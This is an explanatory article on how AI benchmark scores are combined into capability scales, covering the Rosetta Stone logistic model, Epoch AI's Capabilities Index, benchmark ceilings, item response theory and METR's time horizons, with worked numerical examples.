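*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, predicts the score of model m on benchmark b with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Forecasters fit the same logistic curve with log compute in place of capability.

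Nobody can measure capability directly, so a program has to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, predicts each known score, and then adjusts these values to minimize the sum of squared errors plus a small penalty for large values. The researchers applied this method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They did not use compute or release dates in this fit.

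Missing scores distort a fitted capability much less than an average. If the four invented benchmarks with a slope of 2 and midpoints from 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP are given difficulties of 22, 23, 24 and 25, a model with a capability of 24 scores 98.2%, 88.1%, 50.0% and 11.9% on them. Its average depends heavily on which scores the developer publishes, but each score implies the same capability. Dividing a score's logit by the slope gives the model's distance from the benchmark's difficulty, so 88.1% (a logit of 2) puts the model 1 unit above 23, and 11.9% (a logit of −2) puts it 1 unit below 25.

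Estimating how hard each benchmark is requires models with scores on several benchmarks. If the same models score 88% on one benchmark and 50% on another, the second must be harder. Two benchmarks with no models in common can still be compared through other benchmarks that share models with both. The researchers dropped models with three or fewer scores because those models did little to connect the benchmarks.

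The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The paper therefore fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of the same idea. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. A model with a given ECI can score very differently on different tests. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists a version of GPT-5 mini that has an ECI of about 142 and scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME competition but 19% on FrontierMath.

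### How much each score counts

Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 takes two invented tests, both with a slope of 0.2 per ECI point. The model scores 98.2% on the easier test, which has a difficulty of 130, and 50% on the harder one, which has a difficulty of 150. The table shows what happens if one of these scores changes by 5 points while the tests' difficulties and slopes stay fixed.

| Change in one score | Equal-weight average | ECI, least squares | ECI, current method |
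|---|---|---|---|
| Harder test, 50% to 55% | +2.5 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Easier test, 98.2% to 93.2% | −2.5 | −0.07 | −0.5 |

The least-squares column uses the method from the Rosetta Stone paper. The nearly solved test has little effect on this fit because the curve is flat there. One ECI point changes the predicted score by 5 percentage points on the harder test but only 0.35 on the easier one. The model's ECI would have to fall by 6.9 points to match the drop on the easier test, but that would lower its predicted score on the harder test from 50% to 20%, so the squared errors are smallest when the ECI barely moves.

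Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current method, a Bayesian model that estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. It assumes that scores vary less near 0% and 100% than in the middle. If the expected score is μ, the typical deviation from it is

2σ_b · √(μ(1 − μ)),

where σ_b is the benchmark's noise level. With σ_b = 0.1, which the last column assumes for both tests, the typical deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50% but only 2.7 points at 98.2%. A 5-point drop on the easier test is then nearly twice the usual noise, so it moves the estimate much more than under least squares. Nearly solved benchmarks therefore have more influence on the current index than the original method would give them.

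Fitted capability scales are still imprecise measures of strong models. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post that adds constant noise to the ECI formula, estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would put a model's ECI at 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% would put it at 176 ± 4. The post describes constant noise as a poor assumption near the ends of the curve, so the margin at 95% is probably too wide.

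A benchmark's slope also affects its influence. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the two tests are equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score carries about seven times as much weight in the estimate for a model near the midpoint, because the weight grows with the square of the slope. WeirdML is more useful for a model at 165, which should score about 98% on ARC-AGI and 83% on WeirdML. At that level, the WeirdML score responds more than three times as strongly to a change in capability as the ARC-AGI score does.

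### The curve determines the distances

Nobody chooses these weights by hand, but they depend on the logistic formula. The Rosetta Stone paper also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The sigmoid explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the line 86.8%, with a typical error of about 10 points for both. As with the curves fitted to compute, the data don't show which shape is right.

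The curve's shape still affects how far apart the models appear. Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 84.5% on one benchmark. On a logistic curve, they are equally far apart in capability. On a straight line, the second gap is about a quarter smaller than the first, and on a Gompertz curve it is 13% larger. If the models came out a year apart, progress looks steady, slowing or accelerating, depending on the curve. Overlapping benchmarks constrain the distances better than one benchmark, since a model near the top of one curve may be in the middle of another.

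Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain in ECI to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of an interval, as they do with IQ. A straight-line trend in ECI is therefore evidence of steady progress only if one accepts the logistic curve.

Forecasting from compute also requires a link between compute and capability. Like *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, the paper assumes that capability is linear in log compute within each model family, so scores again follow a logistic curve in log compute. The curve's slope depends on κ, the capability gained per order of magnitude of compute.

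The paper estimates the effect of compute from only three families of four models each. Its estimates of κ, the capability gain per tenfold increase in compute, are 0.41 for Llama, 0.46 for Llama 2 and 0.28 for Llama 3.1. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4. Without better algorithms, that gain would take 2.3 to 3.8 orders of magnitude more compute, depending on which κ is used. The estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency also depends on κ. It is about sixfold a year with the average κ, but ranges from fourfold with Llama 2's value to twentyfold with Llama 3.1's.

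### Ceilings inside the fit

The logistic formula runs from 0% to 100%, so scores on a benchmark with faulty questions still need a correction. Epoch AI normalises the scores before the fit, using a ceiling below 100% for benchmarks with a known error rate and 100% for the rest.

Ignoring a benchmark's ceiling can produce forecasts above it. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140, a slope of 0.2 and a true ceiling of 80%. Models with ECIs of 140, 150 and 160 score 40.0%, 70.5% and 78.6%. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% and draws a line through the logits of the first and last scores gets a difficulty of 144.8 and a slope of only 0.085. On that curve, a model with an ECI of about 179 scores 95%.

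The fit wrongly attributes a plateau in scores to very hard questions. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's extension of the index, proposes adding a score ceiling to each benchmark for this reason.

An overlooked ceiling can also lower the estimates for strong models. In the example with two tests, if a faulty answer key held the model to 93.2% on the easier one, the current method would lower its estimate by about half an ECI point. The ceiling also affects which models appear in the index, because Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling. A raw score of 55% on the original FrontierMath Tier 4 would count towards the four with a ceiling of 100%, but with the corrected ceiling of 60% it becomes 92% and doesn't count.

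### Which benchmarks are in the fit

Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would still practically double its weight, as the Rosetta Stone paper acknowledges. Epoch AI avoids one form of double counting by including only the corrected score in the fit when a model has scores on both the old and corrected versions of a FrontierMath benchmark.

The researchers checked how much the choice of benchmarks matters by repeating the fit on 100 random subsets. With all the benchmarks, the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year. In 95% of the subsets, the rate was between 0.43 and 0.64. They also split recent benchmarks into those whose results leading developers publish and those whose results they don't. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, or between two and three months of progress at the frontier. Random groupings often produced differences of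 that size, so this isn't good evidence that developers optimise for the tests they report.

A single model's score can depend more on which benchmarks are selected. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the main index, but re-estimates each model's capability using only mathematics or only software engineering benchmarks. A model can have a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155. Epoch AI scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace, so readers can't use these numbers to tell whether mathematics is improving faster than software engineering.

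A fitted scale handles a changing set of tests better than an average does. Replacing an easy benchmark with a hard one doesn't lower every model's result, because the fit accounts for the new test's difficulty. But Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so new results can slightly change the ECI of a model that nobody has retested. A forecaster should therefore save the version of the scores used for each forecast.

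### How well one number predicts

One number per model fits most benchmarks fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that it explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how closely the fit matches known scores, so they don't show how well it would predict a new model's scores.

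Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. The paper cites a separate analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second dimension that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very good in its field.

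*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* uses four numbers instead of one, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicted held-out scores much better than a version with one number. However, the data included results from people, who often do well on ARC-AGI and close to chance on hard science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single number is bound to do worse on such a mixture than on models alone.

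Adding dimensions also requires more data than exists. Only 6% of the possible combinations in the four-number version had a score. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of skills, so the researchers had to assume, for example, that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and the forecast dates for models overtaking people shifted by months or years as a result.

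Sparse data also cause problems for new benchmarks, because scores near zero barely constrain a curve. The Rosetta Stone researchers suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A forecaster who relied on those estimates would predict that models will solve the benchmarks later than they actually do.

Forecasts of capability itself avoid this problem, because the forecaster extends a line that doesn't have to flatten at a ceiling. But a straight line can still miss a change in the rate of progress. The researchers extended the trend from September 2024 and slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when developers widely adopted reasoning models.

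### Modelling individual questions

The ECI assigns a logistic curve to the benchmark as a whole, but a benchmark contains questions of different difficulty, and an average of logistic curves is generally not logistic. Item response theory, a method from psychology for analysing exams, models each question separately. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model with ability θ answers question j correctly is

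p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d_j(θ − z_j))),

where z_j is the question's difficulty and d_j its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The predicted benchmark score is the average of these probabilities.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* uses this for forecasting by assuming that θ rises linearly with log compute. The data came from models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of text. The researchers used 6,612 checkpoints, which are versions of the models saved during training, and 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks.

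They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from models trained on five of the mixtures. For models trained on the other 20, they estimated ability from 50 questions, choosing each one to be as informative as possible given the answers so far. The paper describes this as 50 questions per benchmark, but the 99.9% reduction it claims matches 50 questions out of all 37,682. In their preferred version, they used the probability a model assigned to the correct option instead of marking its answer right or wrong.

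They then used smaller models to predict which of two text mixtures would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. On MMLU and both parts of ARC, the method did about as well as a two-stage fit using the same probabilities. It did better on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa. They found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which they attribute to questions that are too similar in difficulty. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on the hard part of ARC.

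Ability estimated on the easy part of ARC also predicted how scores on the hard part would rise with compute. This would be useful for a benchmark that current models mostly fail, but the method needs the difficulty of the hard questions. It estimates that from models that have already answered them, so it can't forecast scores on an entirely new test.

The main test covered ranking small models but not predicting when large ones will reach a given score. The formula also lets the probability of a correct answer approach 100% on every question, so a question with a wrong answer key can look like a very hard one.

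### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long people typically take to complete it. It fits a logistic curve to a model's success rate against the logarithm of this length, and defines the model's time horizon as the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For a task of length t and a model with horizon H, the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t))),

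where β is the slope. The log of the horizon takes the place of capability, and the log of the task's length takes the place of difficulty. With a horizon of one hour and β = 0.6, a model succeeds on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

METR's time horizon is measured in minutes or hours, which are easier to interpret than ECI points. But it requires human completion times, and the original study used software-related tasks. The Rosetta Stone scale takes less work to build because it reuses existing scores from many subjects.

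The fitted capability scale agrees fairly well with METR's time horizons. The Rosetta Stone paper used about 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a straight line from capability to the log of the time horizon, and the rest to test it. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for a similar prediction from GPQA Diamond scores and a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. According to the line, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, which takes about four months at the frontier's rate of progress.

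Both scales also show faster progress since 2024. On the Rosetta Stone scale, the frontier's rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, while METR's doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the method that found the 2024 change also reported one in 38% of simulations without any acceleration. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that a shared measurement problem could explain the change on both scales. Future agreement between METR's time horizons and the ECI will be even less informative, because Epoch AI now includes the time horizons among the index's 59 benchmarks.

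Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum, but METR can measure it only with the tasks it has. Suppose the ten longest tasks each take people 16 hours and β is 0.6. If we use only these ten tasks, a model that completes seven has an estimated horizon of 43 hours, one that completes eight has 79 hours, and one that completes nine has about 200 hours. A single task can therefore more than double the estimate, and a model that completes all ten has no finite horizon on this curve. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

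Faulty tasks would also limit the horizon. If two of the ten longest tasks were impossible, no model could complete more than eight of the ten, and the estimate would stop at 79 hours however capable models became.
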